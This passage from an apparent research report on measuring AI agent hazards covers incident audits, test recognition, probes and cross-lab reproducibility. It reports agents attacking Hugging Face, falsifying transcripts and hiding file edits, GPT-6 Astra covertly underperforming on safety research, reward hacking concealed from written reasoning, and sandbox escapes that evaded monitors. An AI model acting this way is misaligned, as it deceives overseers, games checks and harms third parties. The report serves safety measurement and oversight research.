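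When every run has the same limit, the Aalen–Johansen figure at that limit is the share of runs that went out of scope. The log is useful because it also gives the figure for any smaller limit. A laboratory that tested to 50 attempts could compare its result at attempt 10 with that of a laboratory that stopped there, without assuming constant hazards. The second laboratory would need such an assumption to extend its own curve to 50.

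Even the comparison at 10 attempts assumes that agents behave the same way under both limits, which is doubtful if they know how many attempts remain. Estimates for later attempts also rest on few runs. If a fifth of the surviving runs end at each attempt, only 13 of 100 reach the tenth.

### What published tests and incident reports record

Bouke examined whether these quantities could be estimated from published evidence by auditing 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of agents from January 2025 to September 2026. The table shows what the evaluations recorded.

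| Information | Evaluations, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope effect or violation of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of the above | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separate from successful ones | 11, and 12 in part |
| Exhausted budget separate from failure | 10, and 10 in part |
| Whether the agent knew its budget | 10 |
| Step-by-step logs released | 20, and 6 in part |
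| Everything needed to estimate the full model | 0 |

The closest was a study of reasoning effort that released 840 runs and recorded blocked calls and exhausted budgets, but had no category for safe stopping. Leaving out safe stops can hide a large effect. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task's specification, so any pass is a cheat. Letting GPT-5 flag the task for a human cut its cheating rate there from 54 to 9 per cent. Bouke notes that this is consistent with a rise in *g*, but the published rates cannot rule out a fall in *a*, since a new option may change everything the agent does.

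In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect, and 19 involved open internet access from a setting meant to be isolated or restricted. These numbers are a reason to build better barriers, but they are not an estimate of *b*, because attempts stopped by a barrier are rarely published as incidents and the reports seldom give the number of failed attempts before the successful one. An out-of-scope effect is also not necessarily harmful. For example, Bouke counts AISI's July tests among the 20.

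Six incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its scope, and nine reports did not make clear whether it could. The best evidence on impossible tasks comes from OpenAI's report on agents that set up an unsanctioned message board during the ExploitGym evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one, since (0.93/198)/(0.07/700) ≈ 47. Agents with unsolved tasks probably also kept trying for longer, so this is not a ratio of hazards per attempt.

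Thirteen reports describe the agent continuing instead of stopping, and five do not mention stopping. Two of Anthropic's cases show how records of stopping can mislead. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration prevented it, and it tried to give up seven more times. A log that recorded only completed stops would make this agent look persistent. In the other case, the research model stopped after realising its target was real, but it might easily have carried on. When Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most runs.

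Bouke wrote both the model and the audit's questions, so the audit favours what the model needs. A second reader who repeated part of the work agreed only modestly with the first on whether an incident's task was feasible (kappa 0.33) and on what an evaluation counted as an attempt (0.39). Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations against their original sources. Between 19 and 27 evaluations recorded both safe stopping and out-of-scope effects or violations, depending on how one resolves the remaining doubtful answers, but none has the complete set however those answers are resolved.

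### The proposed minimum record

Bouke proposes recording one row of data per attempt. The fields below are for test logs. They would supply the evidence behind an incident report, which has a broader form.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Run, scenario, model and agent, and any group of runs that share a task or work together |
| Feasibility | Whether the agent can complete the task in scope, only out of scope, or not at all |
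| Budget | Number of attempts allowed, and whether the agent knows it |
| Attempt number | Position in the run, in a stated unit |
| Event | Completion, safe stop, blocked attempt, out-of-scope effect, shutdown by a monitor, continuation or another ending |
| Effect | Whether an out-of-scope attempt succeeded, or the value of *b* if the testers fixed it |
| Attempted stop | Whether the agent tried to stop or ask for help, and whether the software let it |
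| Monitor | None, observing only, or ended the run |
| Aftermath | Any detection, recovery or stop after an out-of-scope effect |
| Ending | Whether the run ended or reached its limit |
| Source | Where to find the original log |

The monitor field matters because a monitor that can end a run adds a fourth competing probability to *h*, while one that only watches leaves the process unchanged. The model follows a run only to its first ending, and the aftermath field partly makes up for this. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) scores completion and unauthorised action separately, because an agent can do both, or exceed its authority and still fail. It found unauthorised action in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. Bouke's model would count only the first out-of-scope effect in each run, so it would not distinguish an agent that made one small intrusion from one that made 20.

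Bouke, the proposal's sole author, has tried the estimator only on a small local model, to check that the software worked, and draws no conclusions about agents from that trial. Measured values of *s*, *g*, *a* and *b* are not yet available for any leading model.

### Do hazards stay constant?

Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's chance of failing might be constant throughout a task, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying. He abandoned the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found that the hazard fell as a task went on for every model.

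Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a declining hazard curve cannot show whether the hazard falls within individual tasks, because a mixture of tasks can produce the same decline. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step of an easy task and a 20 per cent chance at each step of a hard one, and faces equal numbers of both. The hazard of each task is constant, but the agent's average hazard falls from 10.5 per cent at the first step to 3 per cent at the eleventh because it has already failed most of the hard tasks by then.

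Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether an agent's hazard is constant. If it is, and the runs are independent, two runs of a task should both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. If the hazard rises during a task, the longer run should succeed less often. Zhao applied this test to data from METR. For the five most capable models in an earlier release, the results count against a constant or falling hazard. In a newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained its estimates of task length. Zhao's conclusion also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued. It concerns only failure at the task, so out-of-scope behaviour could follow a different pattern.

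Direct evidence on rule-breaking suggests that an agent's hazard per attempt changes. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, had users state a safety rule, such as asking before deleting an email, and return to the task later. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4 per cent of cases when the rule was far back in a long conversation, compared with 1.0 per cent when the conversation was short or the user restated the rule. Mistakes also cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which one tool call that departed from the expected path was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next would too.

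An instruction to persist can raise an agent's hazard per attempt as well as the number of attempts it makes. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. When the testers told the agents to finish and sent them back to work after each stop, violations of rules in internal documents rose from 32.2 to 43.6 per cent. In half of all the cases where an agent broke a rule only under this pressure, it did so before the testers first sent it back. The opening instruction must therefore have made agents less willing to stop, readier to break rules, or both. An operator who gives such an instruction but uses hazards measured without it would allow too many attempts.

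### Independence, units and missing records

The calculation for 20 agents fails if they influence one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined the Hugging Face attack. Without independence, the formula's 85 per cent could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if all 20 agents always behave alike, to 100 per cent, if their out-of-scope effects rarely coincide. Agents that share discoveries may also have a higher *e* than isolated ones, in which case even 9 per cent would be too low.

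Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that sought out other agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. Because remaining budget can affect what an agent does, the record has a field for whether the agent knows its limit.

Hazards per attempt are also hard to compare because evaluations define an attempt differently. Bouke counted 17 units in the 102 evaluations, from a single tool call to a minute of time. If every tool call carried a 1 per cent hazard, a turn of five calls would carry 4.9 per cent, so two laboratories could report very different hazards for the same behaviour. Converting between units works only if the calls are equally risky, and reading a file is seldom as risky as sending one to a stranger. Shen and colleagues count safety-critical opportunities instead of turns. They show that if the chance of a violation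 at each opportunity never falls below ε, the chance of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*, even when the steps depend on one another. If ε is 1 per cent, the chance over 100 opportunities is at least 63 per cent. Testers would still have to agree on what counts as an opportunity.

All these estimates also depend on complete logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. If an agent hides out-of-scope attempts, the estimates of *a* and *e* will be too low. Investigators can also miss events without any deception. Anthropic found three incidents in its first search but overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. It found a fourth when it went through those transcripts in August.

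## Test recognition and the measurement of internal states

Operators want to know how an agent will behave in deployment, but a complete test log only shows what it did under test. Measuring the slush on a runway does not change its depth, whereas language models often recognise tests, and some behave differently when they do. Testers have therefore begun to look for evidence in a model's written reasoning and internal activations as well as in its actions.

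### How a model differs from a runway

Most of what a pilot needs to know about a runway lies on its surface, and an inspector can record it as a type of contaminant, a depth and a percentage of coverage. A language model's state has far more parts. It includes billions of parameters, which usually stay fixed until the developer trains a new version, and the activations, which the model computes from the current context each time it produces a token. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 activations per layer, for instance, computes 640,000 activations per token. No single number corresponds to a willingness to leave a sandbox, and the same parameters can produce careful behaviour in one context and reckless behaviour in another.

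Internal states also lack an agreed unit. Every airport measures slush depth in millimetres, but researchers report a model's test recognition as a share of transcripts, a score out of ten or the output of a small classifier. No standard method exists for converting one into another.

Measuring can disturb physical things too. Slush drags on the wheel of a friction-measuring machine, for example, by an amount that depends on the machine and the slush. But a model's reaction to a test can depend on anything in the prompt, tools or task that suggests it is being tested, and a new version may detect hints that the previous one did not.

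A model is easier to study than a runway in one respect, because anyone who has the parameters can copy the model, rerun it on the same context with one word changed, and read every activation without altering any of them. An airport cannot repeat a landing on the same slush, since the first landing disturbs it. The main difficulty with a model is interpreting the activations.

### How often models recognise a test

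AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on a UK government test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Other developers' models show the same tendency. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

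Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic scores transcripts from automated audits. An investigator with tools for interpreting activations reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. In Anthropic's own figures, 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

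The two figures for Mythos 5.2 do not conflict. AISI's figure includes cases in which the model considers the possibility of a test and then ignores it, while Anthropic's excludes them, and the scenarios were different. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the system card for the older Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered whether it was under test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. For the same reasons, comparing this figure with those for Mythos 5.2 does not establish a trend.

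Counting what a model writes about tests is also unreliable. Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more comments of this kind than Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same set of summaries, says Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, with no large change in how it reasoned about being tested. Counts also miss awareness that a model does not put in writing. Anthropic describes awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized", and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

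### What recognition does to a measured rate

Let *q* be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, *r* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *u* its rate in the others. The measured rate is then

*m* = *qr* + (1 − *q*)*u*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 per cent of test runs (*m*) and recognises the test in 96 per cent (*q*). Its rate of misbehaviour in the runs where it did not recognise the test (*u*) is 75 per cent (0.03/0.04) if all the misbehaviour happened in those runs, and zero if none of it did. An operator who expects the model to treat its daily work as real cares most about *u*, but can learn almost nothing about it from the published 3 per cent.

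Testers can report runs in which the model recognised the test separately from those in which it did not, but the second group will usually be too small to be conclusive. A test with 1,000 runs would have only 40 in that group, and even if none of them showed the hazard state, the true rate could be as high as about 7.5 per cent by the rule of three. The groups probably also differ in other ways, since scenarios that look like tests may be more extreme.

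Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic measures test awareness in Mythos 5.2 but gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because test recognition is a problem only if it changes behaviour. Anthropic came closer to an experiment with Mythos Preview. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how the company looked for unspoken awareness in the model's activations, then suppressed those representations and studied the effects. This method keeps the scenario fixed, although suppressing one representation may disturb others.

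Test recognition does not always improve behaviour. In the July tests, Mythos 5 attacked real people while treating them as part of an exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies.

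Järviniemi and colleagues recommend keeping runs in which the model wrote that nothing was real, and treating bad behaviour in them as important evidence. Their advice is cautious, like the runway rules, and the July tests justify it because the model's belief that it was in a simulation was wrong.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the evaluation. Repeating the same tests would not resolve this disagreement, but varying the signs of an evaluation while keeping the task the same might.

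### Hidden underperformance

A model can also perform below its ability. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days until the team switched to another model.

OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks to test whether the subject of the work was responsible. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese report on the study, the code in each pair was technically the same. Only the variable and function names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities work. Graders used a checklist that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items under the safety framing and about 16 per cent under the capabilities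 framing, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI then removed runs step by step to see where the gap came from.

| Runs in the comparison | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

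A monitor that searched Astra's reasoning for a decision to hold back would therefore have accounted for very little of the gap. The last row suggests that ethical doubt was related to the gap, but does not prove that doubt caused it. Doubts were probably more common under the safety framing, so removing the runs that contained them would have removed more runs from that side of the comparison. It may also have removed the tasks that Astra would have done badly for some other reason.

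The motive is disputed. OpenAI found no sign in Astra's reasoning that it was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which supports this explanation. In comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, similarly suggests that safety research resembles what models think they should refuse, but is not a clear enough case for them to do so. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objects that an aligned model would have told the user it did not want to help.

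For measurement, how much a model underperforms matters more than why. If a hazard test looked like safety research, a model like Astra could score 10 when it was capable of 16, and the tester would understate the capability of the model that customers receive. According to Transformer, OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

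That concession may be too pessimistic about cases like this one. The paired tasks revealed the gap without anyone looking inside the model, and an outside tester could build similar pairs for a model it can only reach over the internet. The method also distinguished Astra from Sol, and earlier versions of Astra from later ones, since the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. However, testers have to guess which framing matters, and comparing tasks about databases with tasks about spreadsheets would not have revealed the gap.

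### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they act or answer. Monitors can read it, and it sometimes contains a plain statement of what the model is about to do. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google calls this monitoring one of its most effective techniques.

A model's written reasoning is itself an output, and training can change it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good grade by a shortcut the designers did not intend) had affected the written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by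 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model did not discuss rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed fell only from 89 to 80. A count of suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though hacking had become more common and harder to see. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the amount of discussion stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model discuss its hacks less.

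Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason and urges other companies to do the same, but this may not be enough. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments that trained a small model on text puzzles and penalised only its final answers. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so reasoning that looks safe makes an answer that looks safe more likely, and training can then reinforce both.

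Newer models also have more control over their written reasoning. OpenAI instructed its models to alter their reasoning in particular ways. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. AISI found that, without written working, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models it had tested before was about six minutes.

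Models' written reasoning can also omit misconduct in ordinary tests. AISI put five leading models through 475 runs each of its cybersecurity evaluations, and all five cheated in some of them. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models wrote almost nothing about the step where they cheated. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

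Monitoring would be even less reliable without access to the model's reasoning. AISI also tested a monitor that had access only to actions. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI ran these tests with the model's safeguards switched off.

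Some evidence suggests that the chain of thought is still worth monitoring. AISI found that models still struggle to keep specified content out of reasoning tens of thousands of words long, and its monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and OpenAI's worst results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It is much less clear how often models do anything similar without instructions.

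A monitor can act when a model writes that it is about to break a rule, but a chain of thought with no such admission is only weak evidence that the model is following the rules, and it is weaker still if the developer has trained on the chain of thought. A hazard report that counts admissions should therefore state whether training put any pressure on the reasoning. Without that information, readers cannot interpret a fall in the count.

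### How a linear probe works

A model's activations might reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. A tester could build one to detect deception.

1. Collect examples with known labels, such as 1,000 answers that the model gave after an instruction to be honest and 1,000 that it gave after an instruction to lie.
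2. Run each example through the model and save the activations at one layer, a list of numbers *x*.
3. Fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)) is close to 1 for lies and close to 0 for honest answers. The model itself does not change.
4. Score examples that played no part in the fitting, and choose a threshold above which the probe raises a flag.

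A simple probe might use only two activations, 1.2 and 0.4, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The sum is then 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations.

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance with the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on how common lies are, so it is convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to how one will perform in use. As with automated graders, false alarms outnumber correct flags when violations are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a probe catches 95 per cent of lies but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers, only about 9 per cent of its flags will be right.

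A more basic difficulty is that the probe detects whatever separates the two sets of examples. In step 1 that could be deception, but it could just as easily be the presence of an instruction to lie. A probe that detected the instruction would do very well on held-out examples of the same kind but miss a model that misled a user without being told to. Testers can discover this only by trying the probe on lies that were not prompted by an instruction. Construct validity is therefore as much of a problem for internal measurements as for behavioural ones.

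### What internal readings have shown so far

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic's work on early versions of Mythos Preview. In one case, the model gave itself permission to edit a file it should not have touched, then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that representations linked to concealment were active at that moment. A tool that translates activations into ordinary language produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection". The internal reading was useful for an investigation because it contradicted the model's own account.

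However, Anthropic chose these cases because they were striking, and it seems to have had a suspicious action to explain in each. Cases selected this way do not show how often the same representations are active when a model is tidying up for honest reasons.

A reading can also be right about what a model represents and still be a poor guide to what it does. When a user forgot to supply a tool for deleting files, Mythos Preview emptied the files instead, even though a representation that Anthropic had labelled as guilt and shame was active. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often correctly noted the limits of its task in its reasoning and then exceeded them. A probe that detected knowledge of a rule would have given a reassuring reading in both cases.

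Some internal states affect behaviour. Anthropic found that representations of positive emotions in Mythos Preview made the model deliberate less and act more impulsively, while those of negative emotions made it more cautious. Such findings are more useful for measuring hazards than correlations, because they identify a state that makes a particular failure more likely.

Developers already use such methods. Google lists "introspection probes" among Argon's safeguards, though Mowshowitz complains that it keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets. OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring now that Astra's reasoning has become less dependable. An AISI team is studying internal signs of deliberate underperformance, and Bloom and Cooney's *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging* presents its preliminary results. AISI's introduction to the field, *Technical primer* (2026),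 cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

### What would make an internal reading a standard

A standard reading would need ground truth, an independent way to establish the state it is meant to detect. For slush, a ruler is enough. For deliberate underperformance, researchers can train a model to hold back and test whether a probe detects it, but planted behaviour may look different inside the model from behaviour that emerged by accident. Astra offers a better test because OpenAI knows that the gap exists, which framing produces it and roughly when in training it appeared. A sound probe for underperformance should give a higher score on the safety version of each pair than on the capabilities version, and should show no difference for the early versions of Astra.

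The reading would also need to be calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of the answers scoring 0.8 were lies. A probe calibrated on its training data will lose that calibration when lies become more or less common. If lies made up half the training examples, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is a lie. Where only one answer in 1,000 is a lie, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 999, or a probability of 0.4 per cent. Correcting for this requires knowing the true frequency of lies, which is usually what the tester is trying to find out. Anthropic's scale from 1 to 10 defines its levels in words rather than as probabilities, but two judges might still disagree on whether a transcript is a 5 or a 6.

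Moving a probe between models is even harder. Its weights are fitted to one network's activations, and even two models of the same size will generally arrange their activations differently. A standard would therefore have to specify how to build a probe, including the labelled examples, the rule for choosing a layer and the test data, and each developer would fit its own. Probes built this way might still give inconsistent readings, as friction machines do. Every new model version would need a new probe and new checks, and the old reading would need an expiry date.

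Outsiders would also have to be able to check the result, but most cannot see a commercial model's activations. The developer would have to grant access or run the recipe itself and publish what it found. It would have to keep the probe out of training, too. Google's run showed how quickly a penalty can separate what a model writes from what it does, and training a model to satisfy a probe might similarly separate the probe's readings from the state they are meant to measure.

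A developer could still use a probe only to compare like with like, as UK inspectors use friction machines. It could apply the same probe to one model with and without a new safeguard, or to the same task with and without signs of a test, and learn something from the difference even if the absolute score meant little. Paired tasks like OpenAI's are closer to being ready for comparisons between companies, because they need no access to activations and they measure a difference in completed work.

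## Agreement between testers in different organisations and countries

Two institutes could run OpenAI's paired tasks on the same model and find different gaps, for example 6 points and 2 points. Chemists and engineers have dealt with such disagreements for more than a century. They give laboratories the same material to test and the same written procedure, then compare the results.

### How laboratories check one another

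A reference material is a substance uniform and stable enough for laboratories to check their methods against it. The US standards agency NIST sells jars of peanut butter with a certificate that lists its nutrients. A food laboratory whose figures differ from those on the certificate knows to look for a fault in its procedure.

The nearest AI equivalent would be a model with frozen weights that misbehaves at a known rate under stated conditions. A model that testers can reach only through its developer's servers is a poor reference because the developer can update or withdraw it. Open-weight models are better, but hosting companies sometimes compress the weights to save memory, so institutes that use different hosts may test slightly different models.

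A set of test questions can also serve as a reference, but sharing it can make it less useful because developers may train on it. NIST avoids this problem by keeping test data on its own servers. In TrojAI, a US government programme on models with hidden triggers for bad behaviour, researchers sent NIST their detection software, and NIST ran it on models they had never seen. NIST could score the software because it knew which models had a planted trigger, but testers have known correct answers for few other hazardous states.

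A written procedure for an agent test would have to specify the prompts, tools, sampling settings, token limit, number of runs and grading rules. Leaving out one item can matter a great deal, as the step limit did in the CLASHarness benchmark.

Laboratories can get different results even when they follow the same procedure, and an interlaboratory comparison estimates how large those differences are. Suppose five institutes each run the same database agent 200 times independently and find wrongful deletions in 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 per cent of runs. The average is 7 per cent. Chance alone would give these results a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, but the actual standard deviation is 3.2. Variances add, so differences between the institutes contribute a standard deviation of about √(3.2² − 1.8²) = 2.6 points.

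Laboratories often quote a reproducibility limit, which is 2.8 times the overall standard deviation. Two laboratories that test the same thing should differ by less than this limit about 95 per cent of the time. In this example, the limit is about 9 percentage points. If one institute reported 4 per cent for one company's agent and a second institute reported 12 per cent for another company's agent, a regulator could not conclude that the agents differed. Longer tests would help only a little, because most of the spread comes from differences between the institutes.

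### The joint tests of the safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments formed in November 2024, has come closest to making such comparisons. It ran three joint exercises in its first nine months.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General academic knowledge, invented answers to questions about a supplied text, and multilingual ability |
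| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks |
| July 2025 | UK, Singapore and Japan | A mix of open and closed models | Agent tasks on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

In the pilot, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes documented how they ran their tests so that they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. The network also ran the model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect. Members then debugged the code together, since disagreements between institutes can come from programming mistakes as easily as from the model.

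The second exercise, which the network describes in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Members also compared the verdicts of the language model that graded the answers with those of human reviewers, and found that its reliability varied with both. A higher violation rate in Telugu than in English could therefore reflect the safeguards, the translation or the grader. To separate these causes, at least two institutes would have to translate the same prompts and grade the same answers in the same language.

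Testing agents adds more sources of disagreement, because testers also choose the tools and the number of attempts. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the third exercise aimed to build better, shared ways to test agents. The members therefore paid more attention to problems of method than to the models' scores. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Several teams ran the same set of tests, as an interlaboratory comparison requires, but the network does not appear to have published a reproducibility limit for any of its exercises.

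In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the UK had become coordinator. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* followed the meeting, and the members continued the work in Seoul, where they produced a document on best practice. Such guidance is a step towards a written procedure, but it leaves more decisions to the tester than a procedure would. For example, two institutes could both follow advice to record their token limits and still choose different limits.

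### When companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some external safeguards so that the other could complete its tests.

A ranking of models can depend heavily on how the tester scores them. When OpenAI asked factual questions that models often get wrong, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more false answers. A tester who counted only false answers would rank the Claude models higher, but one who also penalised refusals might not.

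The published accounts cautioned against exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models much better than the other's. The exercise also could not show how much the results depended on who ran the tests, because OpenAI did not independently repeat Anthropic's tests of o3 using the same procedure.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

A single number that every company can calculate in the same way would avoid many of these difficulties. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where they call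 perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results to get the log-perplexity, or loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

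Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the four tokens in a text. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15. Perplexity is *e*^1.15, or about 3.2. The model predicts this text about as well as if it were choosing each token from 3.2 equally likely options.

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki reports that the models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once they reached about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

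There may be little time to agree on a limit above that range. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. OpenAI has an internal model at 0.732, and at that pace a successor would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks.

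### Tokenisers and test texts

Companies cannot directly compare their log-perplexities, because their models use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a document, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 240. If the first model's tokeniser divides the document into 250 tokens and the second's divides it into 300, their log-perplexities are 240/250 = 0.96 and 240/300 = 0.80. The second model's lower score makes it look better, although both models predict the document equally well.

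Dividing by bytes instead of tokens solves this problem. Both models then score 240/(1,000 × ln 2), or about 0.35 bits per byte. Microsoft did not need this conversion when it published a score for its MAI-2 Base model, because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. The model scored 0.819, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests bits per byte for wider comparisons.

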